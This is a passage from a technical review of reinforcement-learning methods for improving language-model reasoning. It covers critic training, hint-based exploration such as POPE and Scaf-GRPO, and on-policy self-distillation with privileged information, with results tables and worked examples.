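$$r_{\text{verdict}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v(c) = R(x,y)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{revision}} = R(x,y')$$

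They can disagree, as these made-up critiques of attempts at $3(x+4) - 5 = 22$ show:

| Attempt | Critique | Revision | Verdict reward | Revision reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 23/3$ | "Wrong." | $x = 9$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x = 23/3$ | "Correct, but multiply the 4 by 3 as well." | $x = 5$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x = 5$ | "Wrong. Check the bracket." | $x = 5$ | 0 | 1 |

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Critique-RL* that the revision reward alone trains poor critics, even though it looks closer to what a critique is for. When they rewarded every correct revision, the critic became too cautious, protecting correct answers but leaving many errors alone. When they gave a reward of 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for preserving a correct one, the critic repaired more errors but also turned more correct answers into wrong ones. In both cases, it got better at judging one kind of attempt,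 correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

Their remedy trains the critic in two stages, first on the verdict reward alone, then on the revision reward plus a fifth of the verdict reward, with a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic. On MATH, a 3B solver scored 36.9% alone, 44.2% with a critic trained by SFT, and 48.6% with the two-stage critic. Skipping the first stage gave 47.6%, and stopping after it gave 45.9%.

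These gains occur when the solver has the critic's help. The solver's parameters stay fixed while the critic trains, so without the critic it still scores 36.9%. The main experiments don't measure whether the critic itself became better at solving problems.

*Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to solve, critique and correct. A correct first solution earns 1, and a correct correction earns 1 plus a bonus. A critique earns the share of corrections written after it that are right, and averaging over several corrections makes this reward depend less on luck. A rule-based check subtracts 1 if it detects invented content.

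The model critiques its current attempts instead of stored ones. As in DAgger, this matters because the critic needs practice on the mistakes the solver makes now. When Bao and colleagues kept the first solutions fixed during training, accuracy rose and then fell.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the joint training raised accuracy after self-correction from 72.6% to 76.6%. When revising, the model corrected wrong answers on 11.7% of the problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 6.4%. It had no outside critic, so this counts as unaided performance, although the model has to write three texts per problem. The accuracy of its first answers fell from 73.9% to 71.3%, even though training rewarded them too, so the model had mainly learned to revise. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, first-answer accuracy rose from 51.9% to 53.2%.

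Wang, Song and colleagues tried to improve the first answer directly by rewarding good self-checking within an attempt. In a second stage of training, GPT-4o scored how truthful, specific and useful the checks were, and the model also earned a reward for correct answers. The 7B model's average on the four tests rose from 61.7% to 65.1%. With either reward alone, a 1.5B model's AIME 2024 score levelled off between 42% and 44%. With both, it peaked near 49% during training, but the final score they report is 44.2%, so there is little sign that rewarding the checks added anything.

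## Does the skill remain when hints are withdrawn?

Training on scores stalls on the hardest problems because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. A hint can help the model succeed for the first time, but it is worth using only if the model also gets better at solving the problem without the hint.

### Starting partway through a solution

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *POPE* (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. They collected 256 mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. They allowed each attempt up to 32,000 tokens so that a problem wouldn't count as hard just because the answers were cut short.

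"Hard" here means that successes are very rare but possible. Even after 128 failures, a success rate of up to 2.3% remains plausible. In the paper's main results, the untrained model gets 0.57% of its attempts at these problems right and solves 7.4% of them within 16 attempts.

POPE then works as follows:

1. The researchers cut a human-written solution at several evenly spaced points.
2. The model tries to continue from each opening, and they keep the shortest one that leads to a correct answer. If none does, they pick a random opening that covers less than a quarter of the solution.
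3. They put this opening in the prompt, with an instruction to study it and carry on from where it stops.
4. The model trains with GRPO on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted versions of the hard problems.

The opening is short because a long one would leave the model little to work out. It is part of the prompt, so the loss doesn't cover its tokens and the model learns only from what it writes itself. The unhinted versions let the model practice without the opening, as at test time. At first nearly all of those attempts fail, but once the hinted practice makes unaided successes more common, GRPO can reinforce them directly.

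### Other routes to a first success

Hints need solutions, so Qu and colleagues first tried several methods that don't.

Two of these methods make the model's choice of tokens more varied. One adds a bonus for high *entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The other loosens GRPO's limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability, so that rare successes have more effect. With either method, the model did not solve many more hard problems than it did with ordinary RL, and entropy grew until the model was choosing tokens almost at random.

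Another method trains for pass@k directly, by giving credit to a whole group of attempts when at least one succeeds. Results got worse as $k$ increased. If every attempt fails, pass@k is zero, so there is still nothing to learn from. When one attempt succeeds, the failures share its credit, which weakens an already rare signal. With one success in eight attempts and $k = 4$, each failure gets 43% as much credit as the success.

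A more natural idea, adding easier problems in the hope that the skills carry over, worked less well than training on the hard problems alone. The researchers mixed in 256 problems that the model solved about 30% of the time. The model solved more hard problems at first, but its progress soon levelled off and it ended up solving fewer. Problems with a 60% success rate made the result worse still.

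Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, a tendency of on-policy RL to keep improving where it already earns rewards at the expense of everything else. With eight attempts per problem, roughly 94% of groups contain both right and wrong answers for the easy problems, which have a 30% success rate, compared with about 4.5% for the hard problems, which have a 0.57% success rate. The easy problems therefore produce about 21 informative groups for each one from the hard problems, and updates from both sets change the same parameters.

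This imbalance alone would slow progress on the hard problems, whatever the easy ones were about. To test whether the content of the easy problems also matters, the researchers trained on just one hard problem and one easy one. An easy problem on an unrelated topic delayed success on the hard problem much more than a closely related one of the same difficulty, so content matters as well as number. The paper is inconsistent about whether the related problem was slightly better or worse than no easy problem at all. The only addition that clearly sped up learning was a hinted version of the hard problem.

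Finally, the researchers ran SFT on the human solutions, using either the full solutions or the same short openings followed by a correct continuation from the model. The table gives the unaided results for each kind of training. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, which is usually harder than AIME.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
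|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% | 48.1% |
| SFT on openings and own continuations | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% | 50.9% |
| RL, hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| RL, hard problems with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| RL, hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
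| RL, hard with hints and 256 easy | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% | 67.2% |
| RL, hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% | 60.1% |
| RL, hard with hints and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% | 70.4% |

SFT on the full human solutions made the model much worse at both competitions, although the same solutions were useful as hints. Qu and colleagues explain that with many passes the model memorized the solutions and lost the variety that RL needs, while with few passes it could write neither in its own style nor in that of the solutions.

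### How much the hints added

The paper's best-known result is 58% pass@1 on AIME 2025, against 48% for the untrained model, after training on hard problems with hints and 256 easy problems. But the same mixture without hints reached 57.2%, so the hints account for less than two of the roughly ten points gained, or about half a problem on a 30-problem test. With 1,000 easy problems, the hints made no difference to the AIME score.

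Hints helped more on HMMT. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, they raised pass@1 by 3.4 points and pass@16 by 10.3 points (about three of 30 problems). This is some evidence that practice on hard problems transfers to new problems of similar difficulty.

Ordinary RL reached 13.6% pass@1 on the hard problems without any hints, which is higher than one would expect if it got no signal. Presumably a few lucky successes were enough to start the learning. Hints added only two points to pass@1 but almost ten to pass@16, so their main effect was to spread success over more problems. Their benefit was clearest when easy problems were present. Adding 1,000 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2% without hints, but it was still 14.0% with them. Because the model had trained on all these hard problems, the scores show that the skill remains when hints are removed, but not that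 it extends to other problems.

### Why restating the hint matters

Qu and colleagues suggest why practice with a hint could help a model without one. In their account, a problem becomes manageable once the model reaches certain points in the solution. The hint puts the model at one of these points, and RL teaches it to finish from there. Afterwards, an unaided attempt only has to reach a point close enough to the ones the model knows, instead of finding the whole solution.

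Without the hint, a model might still never get near such a point. The researchers think it helps that models with long chains of thought tend to go back over earlier steps. Given $3(x+4) = 27$ as a hint for $3(x+4) - 5 = 22$, a model might write "Let me check this. The original equation has a 5 subtracted on the left, so adding 5 to both sides gives 27." The attempt then contains part of the route from the original problem to the hint, and a model without the hint could plausibly take the same steps.

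To test this explanation, the researchers changed the hinted prompts to instruct the model to use the hint and start from the next new step, without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning anything in the hint. After training with this instruction, the model solved more of the hard problems with hints and fewer without them. They also compared the two models' unaided solutions to one of the problems. The model that had been allowed to restate hints used several ideas from that problem's hint, while the other took a different and shallower approach.

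This is the paper's most direct evidence that success with a hint doesn't always carry over to attempts without one. It fits the researchers' account, but another explanation is possible. POPE doesn't train on the hint's own tokens, but if the model repeats the hint in its attempt, it generates those tokens itself, and a correct answer makes them more likely. POPE may therefore teach some of the hint's content in the model's own words, and the changed instruction would prevent that too. Under either explanation, a model that skips straight to the next step doesn't practice producing the part it will later have to find alone.

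### When help starts and stops

POPE shows the same hint for a problem throughout training. Three other methods adjust the help to what the model can currently do.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaf-GRPO*, give no hints for the first 15% of training. Many early failures have simple causes, such as an unfamiliar answer format, and disappear with practice. After that, a problem that still defeats every attempt in a group qualifies for help at three levels, which the DeepSeek-R1 model wrote in advance from the reference solutions. For the equation above, they might be:

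- **Knowledge:** "An equation stays true if you do the same thing to both sides."
- **Planning:** "Undo what is outside the bracket first, then deal with the bracket."
- **Solution:** "Add 5 to both sides to get $3(x+4) = 27$."

The training program reveals the hints bit by bit, starting with the most abstract, until the model gets the answer right. The successful attempt then replaces one of the failures in the group. The failures came from the problem alone, while the success came with a hint, so training reinforces correct solutions only on prompts that contain a hint. Any improvement on problems without hints has to carry over from training on those prompts.

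*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model only on prompts without hints. In every pass through the data, the model attempts each problem unaided, and ordinary RL uses only these attempts. Before each pass after the first, RGPO adds a segment of the reference solution to a problem's hint if all the unaided attempts failed, and removes one if any succeeded. For problems with a hint, the model also writes new solutions after seeing the hint, its earlier attempt and that attempt's score. If one of these scores higher than every unaided attempt, RGPO uses SFT to train the model to produce that solution from the problem alone.

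At equal cost, this finds a correct solution more often than unaided attempts whenever the hint raises the chance of success. If $p$ is the success rate without the hint and $s$ the rate with it, then $K$ unaided and $K_g$ hinted attempts include at least one success with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g}$$

With $p = 0.01$, $s = 0.3$ and four attempts of each kind, the chance of at least one success is 77%, compared with 8% for eight unaided attempts. Under the rule for removing hints, with four unaided attempts per pass, hints tend to shrink once the model's unaided success rate exceeds about 16%.

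In practice, the schedule could not be very gradual. Phan and colleagues' main experiments lasted three passes, which implies that each solution was split into two segments. If the model kept failing a problem, it would see half the solution in the second pass and all of it, up to a length limit, in the third.

In *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model, GPT-5.5, decides what help to give the student model. Every ten training steps, it reads records of the student's attempts, looks for recurring mistakes and writes advice for each type of task. The system tests new advice on tasks set aside for this, comparing the student's success under the new advice, the old advice and no advice. GPT-5.5 then chooses what to keep and how often to show it, up to half of the groups for each type of task. In mathematics, it also sets how much of each problem's reference solution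 the student sees.

One run used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Early on, GPT-5.5 wrote whole procedures for the student. For example, it explained how to do tasks with two objects, because the student often put down the first object and never looked for the second. Between steps 50 and 80, it withdrew most of this advice. Later it added short reminders to address remaining mistakes, such as a reminder not to move the first object again.

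| Method | Form of the hint | When it appears | How it goes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Opening of a human solution | From the start, on half of the prompts for hard problems | It stays, alongside unhinted practice |
| Scaf-GRPO | Concept, plan, then a concrete step | After 15% of training, when a whole group fails | The model succeeds without it |
| RGPO | Segments of the reference solution | From the second pass, if unaided attempts failed | One segment at a time after unaided successes |
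| AutoScaffold | Advice for a type of task, plus solution openings in mathematics | When GPT-5.5 decides, with advice in at most half of the groups | GPT-5.5 shortens it, shows it less often or deletes it |

### Results without hints

All three methods beat RL without hints when the researchers tested the models on the bare problems:

| Method | Model | Tests | Before training | RL without hints | RL with hints |
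|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaf-GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Seven in mathematics | 18.7% | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Scaf-GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Seven in mathematics | 27.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Scaf-GRPO | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Seven in mathematics | 17.6% | 26.1% | 28.8% |
| RGPO | Qwen2.5-3B | Four in mathematics | 16.1% | 19.7% | 26.8% |
| RGPO | Qwen2.5-3B | Three in science and general knowledge | 28.3% | 28.3% | 32.2% |
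| AutoScaffold | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Six in mathematics | 65.8% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| AutoScaffold | Nemotron-1.5B | Five in mathematics | 53.1% | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| AutoScaffold | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | ALFWorld | 4.1% | 86.7% | 93.9% |

The gains in mathematics range from about one point to seven, and the larger ones need some caution. Scaf-GRPO's most prominent figure is a 44% relative improvement on AIME 2024 for the 7B model, which means 13 correct answers out of 30 instead of nine, with one attempt at each problem and the best checkpoint of the run. The method may also help less with stronger models. *AutoScaffold* includes a comparison on Qwen3-4B-Instruct in which Scaf-GRPO averages 68.5% and ordinary GRPO 68.7%, using figures from a paper on another hint method, SAGE. SFT on solutions scores only 41.5% there, far below the untrained model, much as in POPE.

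RGPO has the largest gain in mathematics, but its baseline, ordinary GRPO, looks weak. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500 only from 39.8% to 44.0%. In Zhang, Wu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised the score of a smaller model that specializes in mathematics from 32.8% to 72.2%. RGPO's improvement outside mathematics is more encouraging, since ordinary GRPO brought none there. With a 2B model that reads images, RGPO beat GRPO by 1.1 points on one test and 4.0 on another.

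Some of what RGPO teaches may have little to do with reasoning, because solutions written with a hint can be as unsound as any others. In one example from the paper, the model has to find the smallest perfect square above 1 whose number of factors is also a perfect square. Its first attempt gave the correct answer, 36, but in the wrong format, so it scored 0. The revised attempt, written with a hint, put 36 in the required format and scored full marks, which made it eligible for training. The revised solution includes an irrelevant discussion of perfect numbers, and it confirms that 36 has nine factors but never rules out 4, 9, 16 and 25.

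AutoScaffold's largest gain was on ALFWorld, but its search-based question answering also improved, from 42.1% to 46.1%. RL without hints had no access to GPT-5.5, however, so the comparison can't separate the value of hints from the value of a much stronger model's advice. Bad advice was also worse than none. RL without advice reached 86.7% on ALFWorld, but success was only 79.8% when the researchers skipped the trials on reserved tasks and 78.6% when they used a fixed set of tips from an earlier project.

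### Signs of dependence

If models come to rely on hints, then more help in training should eventually mean worse performance without it. Each of the three papers includes a version of this test:

| Experiment | No hints | Recommended amount | More help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaf-GRPO, hints from the first step | 45.2% | 50.9% | about 46.2% |
| Scaf-GRPO, each level of hint shown all at once | 45.2% | 50.9% | 47.7% |
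| AutoScaffold on ALFWorld, advice in every group | 86.7% | 93.9% | 86.0% |
| RGPO simulation, full solution always shown | 0.0% | 99.5% | 1.0% |

The last row comes from an artificial task that Phan and colleagues designed to make the effect visible. The learner, which is not a language model, can either make a series of choices with 16 options each or guess directly among 100 final answers. Hard problems include four choices on which it starts with no preference, so its chance of guessing all four correctly is one in 65,536. Ordinary GRPO never learned the hard problems. When the full solution was always shown, the learner could read off the final answer, and without the solution its success fell to 1%, the rate for pure guessing. It also failed on the easy problems, which ordinary GRPO had learned almost perfectly.

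Training on problems without hints didn't stop the learner from memorizing answers. When Phan and colleagues always showed it the full solution but otherwise kept RGPO's procedure, it solved 71% of the hard training problems unaided but only 1% of new ones. Checking the hinted attempts also mattered. Some of the reference solutions contained deliberate errors, and when the learner trained on hinted attempts whose answers hadn't been checked, it solved only 12.8% of new hard problems.

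A simulation with a built-in shortcut can show how training might fail, but not how often it does. Phan and colleagues saw a similar pattern, though, when they gave a real model complete hints. The model soon wrote answers of only a few tokens and scored high in training, but it continued to do poorly without hints.

The drops for Scaf-GRPO and AutoScaffold are harder to interpret, because a lower unaided score can have causes other than dependence on hints. Hinted attempts replace unaided practice. Strong hints can also make every attempt in a group succeed, which brings back the problem they were meant to solve. A clear test for dependence would compare each trained model's scores with and without hints, as Qu and colleagues did when they stopped their model from restating the hints.

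A model doesn't always need a final stage without hints. POPE never withdraws them, and AutoScaffold's training of Nemotron-1.5B ended with an average of 26.7% of each reference solution still in the prompt, only slightly less than the 28.7% it started with. Both models still improved on problems without hints. In both cases, the hints left most of the work to the model, and POPE also gave its model regular practice without them.

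Zhang, Wu and colleagues counted how often a model moved from needing a hint on a problem to solving it alone during the first 300 training steps. They compared this with how often an ordinary GRPO model moved from complete failure to success. The totals were 2,670 and 1,123 for the 1.5B mathematics model, but 483 and 434 for the 7B one. The comparison is uneven because the two kinds of event aren't quite the same. The 7B model also had the largest gain on the tests despite the smallest difference in these counts, so the counts do little to explain that gain.

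## What does a student learn from a teacher that has seen the solution?

POPE and similar methods put a hint in the model's own prompt, so the model may practise finishing solutions that it couldn't have started. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the model instead acts as a *student* and answers from the problem alone. A copy of the model, the *teacher*, then goes through the student's answer with a solution or other feedback in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

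### One model in two roles

A training step goes as follows:

1. The student writes an attempt, with only the problem in its prompt.
2. The training program gives the teacher the same problem plus privileged information, such as a worked solution or an error message.
3. The program runs the teacher over the student's attempt. The teacher writes nothing of its own, but at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given what the student has written so far.
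4. The program adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x, c, y_{<t}),\; \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the privileged information, $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to position $t$, $\pi_T$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and $D$ measures how far apart the two are. A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, which is 0 only if $p$ and $q$ agree on every token $v$. *Forward* KL uses the teacher's probabilities as $p$, and *reverse* KL uses the student's.

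Suppose the student is solving $3(x+4) - 5 = 22$ and has just written "$3x +$". The probabilities for the next token might be:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | log(teacher/student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.98 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The forward KL is about 0.61 at this position, and reducing it makes "12" more likely and "4" less likely. If the student wrote "4" and went on to a wrong answer, GRPO would penalize every token of the attempt equally. Self-distillation can instead penalize a single token, even when every attempt in a group fails.

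Because the student wrote the text, the teacher's guidance covers the student's own mistakes, as the expert's labels do in DAgger. According to *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), training with forward KL on a student's own attempts amounts to DAgger's supervised step, except that the teacher supplies probabilities instead of a single choice.

### Learning from error messages and lucky successes

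*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which replaces GRPO's advantages with log-ratios like those in the last column. The privileged information is easy to obtain. If one attempt in a group succeeds, the teacher sees that attempt when scoring the failed ones. In programming, the teacher can also see what happened when the failed program ran, such as a division by zero.

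In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback on its program was "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the same model gave a lower probability to the few tokens that set the end of the range and nearly the same probability to most others.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct on undergraduate questions in four sciences and on calling software tools. Within five hours of training, SDPO reached an average of about 70% and GRPO about 67%. SDPO did better in seven of the ten combinations of model and task, but more than two-thirds of its total lead came from one combination, Olmo in chemistry (80.0% against 56.7%).

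Qwen3-8B's score on 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. Training used half of the tests for each problem, but the paper doesn't mention holding out any problems. The scores therefore seem to show how well each method learned those 131 problems, which is a fair comparison between methods but not evidence of transfer to new problems.

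They also varied what the teacher saw, in shorter runs on the same problems:

| Teacher's extra information | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the failed program | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct program by the student, if it had written one | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed program itself | 39.3% | 44.5% |

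Showing the teacher a correct program helped more than showing it the output of a failed one, and showing it both worked best. Adding the output barely changed how well the teacher could solve the problems, yet it raised the student's accuracy by almost six points. A teacher's own success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much a student will learn from it. Including the failed program itself in the teacher's prompt did harm, apparently because the teacher then tended to stick to it.

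To test whether the gain came from the information or from its placement on particular tokens, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the log-ratios over each attempt, so that every token again got the same advantage. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than the full method, so both the information and its placement seem to matter. The model also has to be good enough to use the feedback. SDPO did only slightly better than GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models, and worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

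### Taking the solution away

In a related method, OPSD, the teacher sees a complete worked solution. It commonly has a second advantage as well, because it runs in Qwen3's *thinking mode*, writing a long chain of thought before answering, while the student answers directly. The two would therefore assign different probabilities to the same tokens even if the teacher saw only the problem, so the student's gains may not come from the solution alone.

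Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, separated the two advantages. They prepared six versions of the solution to each problem, all with the same final answer, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with each. For comparison, one teacher saw only the problem, and another saw the answer to a different problem. The student answered directly in training but used thinking mode when tested on 384 new problems of the same kind. It had solved about 80% of these before training.

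| What the teacher saw | Average length in tokens | Gain after 100 steps, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 0 | 1.8 |
| The answer to another problem | 13 | 1.7 |
| The final answer | 13 | 2.4 |
| The central idea | 76 | 2.2 |
| The main steps | 284 | 2.8 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.1 |
| A summary of the full reasoning | 841 | 2.5 |
| The full reasoning, including any detours | 4,916 | 2.4 |

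More than half of the largest gain appeared without any solution, and a wrong answer did no harm. The polished solution added 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.4, which would count as a real effect if it were the only comparison. But six versions were compared, and if the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is about 26%. The result was no longer significant after a standard correction for this. The differences among the versions are even smaller, and three of the six were trained only once.

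On AIME and HMMT problems, the average gain after 50 steps was 4.1 points when the teacher saw no solution, 4.1 when it saw a wrong answer, 4.9 when it saw the polished solution and 2.3 when it saw the full reasoning. With only 90 problems, these differences are well within the noise, but they don't suggest that a fuller solution teaches more.

The solution made a clearer difference to another model, SmolLM3-3B. After 50 steps, the version trained with the full reasoning scored 2.0 points higher than the version trained without a solution. By step 100, both had fallen below the untrained model, though the version trained with the full reasoning had fallen less. When the researchers tested SmolLM3 by having it answer directly, however, the version trained with the full reasoning scored 10.6 points lower than the version trained without a solution.

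Most of what the students learned didn't come from the solution, and they may have learned to use an ability they already had. Qwen's gains were largest on problems that it had never solved in four direct attempts before training, but it had already solved these problems 62% of the time in thinking mode. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's scores on direct answers change parameters that both modes share, which makes the existing ability easier to use.

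### The solution to a different problem

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher a worked solution to a different mathematics problem, with a note that it was neither a solution nor a hint for the current one. They compared this with giving the teacher the correct solution, using three sizes of Qwen3 and three competitions. The student's average score was higher with the irrelevant solution in eight of the nine comparisons and practically equal in the ninth. For Qwen3-8B, the average over the three competitions was 20.4% before training, 31.1% after training with the correct solution and 41.4% after training with the irrelevant one.

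Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found the same pattern with other training data. Their student, Qwen3-8B, answered directly in both training and testing. The last row of the table comes from a separate study by Kaur and colleagues, discussed below, and shows what the same model could do in thinking mode with no extra training:

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
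|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, before training | 25.0% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Direct teacher, correct solution | 66.7% | 49.2% | 30.6% |
| Direct teacher, another problem's solution | 71.9% | 61.7% | 42.2% |
| Thinking teacher, correct solution | 65.3% | 52.8% | 31.7% |
| Thinking teacher, no solution | 63.6% | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Thinking mode, before training | 75.8% | 70.0% | 44.8% |

Training raised the student's AIME score from 25% to 72% with thinking mode off, but the same model already scored higher than 72% with it on. The test settings differed, so the last row is only a rough guide, but it suggests that training mainly taught the student to use abilities it already had when thinking mode is off. A worked example in the teacher's prompt may make the teacher work more carefully, even if the example solves a different problem. The correct solution does this too, but it may also lead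 the teacher to favor tokens that only make sense to a reader who knows the answer.

Shrestha and Tessier tried to test the idea of recovered thinking directly by measuring how closely the changes in the student's probabilities followed the difference between thinking mode and direct answering. The match was close, and closer than the match with the changes that the solution produced in the teacher. But it was about as close when they gave the teacher a different problem, so the measurement can't establish that recovered thinking caused the gains.

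Showing the teacher the correct solution did help in Shrestha and Tessier's mathematics experiments with smaller students and a thinking teacher. It raised the 4B model's scores on all three competitions and the 1.7B model's scores on two. But when the 1.7B model trained on science questions, removing the solution improved its scores on all three science tests. Shrestha and Tessier ran each condition only once, so some of these differences may not reappear.

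In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, replacing the polished solution with one of similar length from another problem lowered accuracy by about two points, and replacing the main steps in the same way had a similar effect. Both drops remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although each came from a single run. The remaining gain was about the same as with no solution, or smaller. The conflict with Ichihara and colleagues' results may come from a difference in testing. Zhang and colleagues tested their model in thinking mode, so training could not recover hidden ability simply by getting it to think. Even in Ichihara and colleagues' experiments, the content of the example seems to matter in some way, since replacing mathematical solutions with physics ones cut accuracy sharply and left many attempts repeating themselves endlessly.

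One control trained Qwen3-4B with a teacher that saw only the problem and, like the student, answered directly. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 23.2% to 1.2%. If the teacher and the student start as the same model with the same prompt and mode, their probabilities are identical and the student should have almost nothing to learn. Something else in the setup, perhaps a difference in prompt wording, probably caused the drop, so this control is weak evidence for the value of worked examples.

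### When the student thinks at length

All these gains came from students that answered directly during training. When Zhang and colleagues had the student think at length instead, with the same teacher and the same solutions, its performance fell. This happened with all three versions of the solution that they tried in Qwen, and with the full reasoning in SmolLM3. The switch also changed how much of each attempt was used for training, because the training loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which included all of a direct answer but only the opening of a long one.

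Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) had already reported such losses in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. They trained five thinking models with teachers that saw full solutions, and each model's average score across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 fell by 0.8 to 6.4 points. Scores fell less when the teacher saw only the final answer.

Their most useful experiment used a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, for the student Qwen3-1.7B:

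| Teacher | What it saw | Student's average |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Only the problem | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Problem and solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student | Problem and solution | 30.8% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the teacher saw the solution. When it did, a two-point gain became a loss of about the same size. Every case had the same 4,096-token limit on training attempts, so the limit alone can't explain the loss.

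Training hurt the models' scores mainly when they were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as before or better. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they matched or fell below their earlier scores, and their answers were much shorter. The student had learned to write short answers like the teacher's, but it didn't have the solution, which was what let the teacher be brief safely.

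Kaur and colleagues propose a mechanism called *fork suppression*. At some points in an attempt, several continuations are plausible and lead to different lines of reasoning. Suppose a student has written $3x + 4 - 5 = 22$. If it doesn't know the answer, it could usefully write "Wait, does the 3 multiply the 4 as well?" A teacher that knows $x = 5$ rarely needs to raise such doubts and makes them less likely. In one attempt that reached the correct answer, the student used the word "but" while correcting itself. A teacher with access to the answer gave that word a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. After training with the larger teacher that saw solutions, Qwen3-1.7B's use of "wait" fell from 3.9 to 2.5 times per thousand tokens. Training with the same teacher without the solutions left the rate almost unchanged.

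This affects how to interpret SDPO's shorter answers. Hübotter and colleagues found that models trained with SDPO gave answers less than a third as long, on average, as those trained with GRPO, and took this as a sign of more efficient reasoning. In their example, the GRPO model wrote "Wait" 25 times, repeated itself and chose the wrong option, so less hesitation was clearly an improvement there. Less hesitation may not be an improvement on a competition problem that takes several false starts.

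But the drop in words of doubt may not be what lowers accuracy, and Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it is. When Zhang and colleagues stopped penalizing these words in direct-answer training, the student used them about as often as before and became no more accurate. Their teachers discouraged such words both in direct answers, where training helped, and in long ones, where it hurt. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjusted the teacher's internal activations so that it encouraged reconsideration and no longer referred to the solution. They report higher accuracy on AIME and HMMT than with ordinary OPSD, and the student reconsidered its steps about as often as before training.

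The same paper describes an especially clear case of imitation. Students trained with ordinary OPSD sometimes justify a step by citing a reference solution that isn't in their prompt. They have learned to write as if they had the solution, which doesn't help them reason without it.

### A better teacher can point the wrong way

There is also a theoretical reason for caution. Even if a teacher scores higher than the student on average, moving the student's probabilities towards the teacher's can make the student worse. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove this for the reverse KL divergence, using a choice among three possible attempts. The following numbers are made up to show the effect:

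| Attempt | Score | Student | Teacher | Student after a reverse-KL step | Student after a forward-KL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 60% | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 70% | 2% | 59.6% | 63.2% |
| Bad | 0 | 20% | 38% | 25.9% | 21.8% |
| Average score | | 0.450 | 0.610 | 0.443 | 0.466 |

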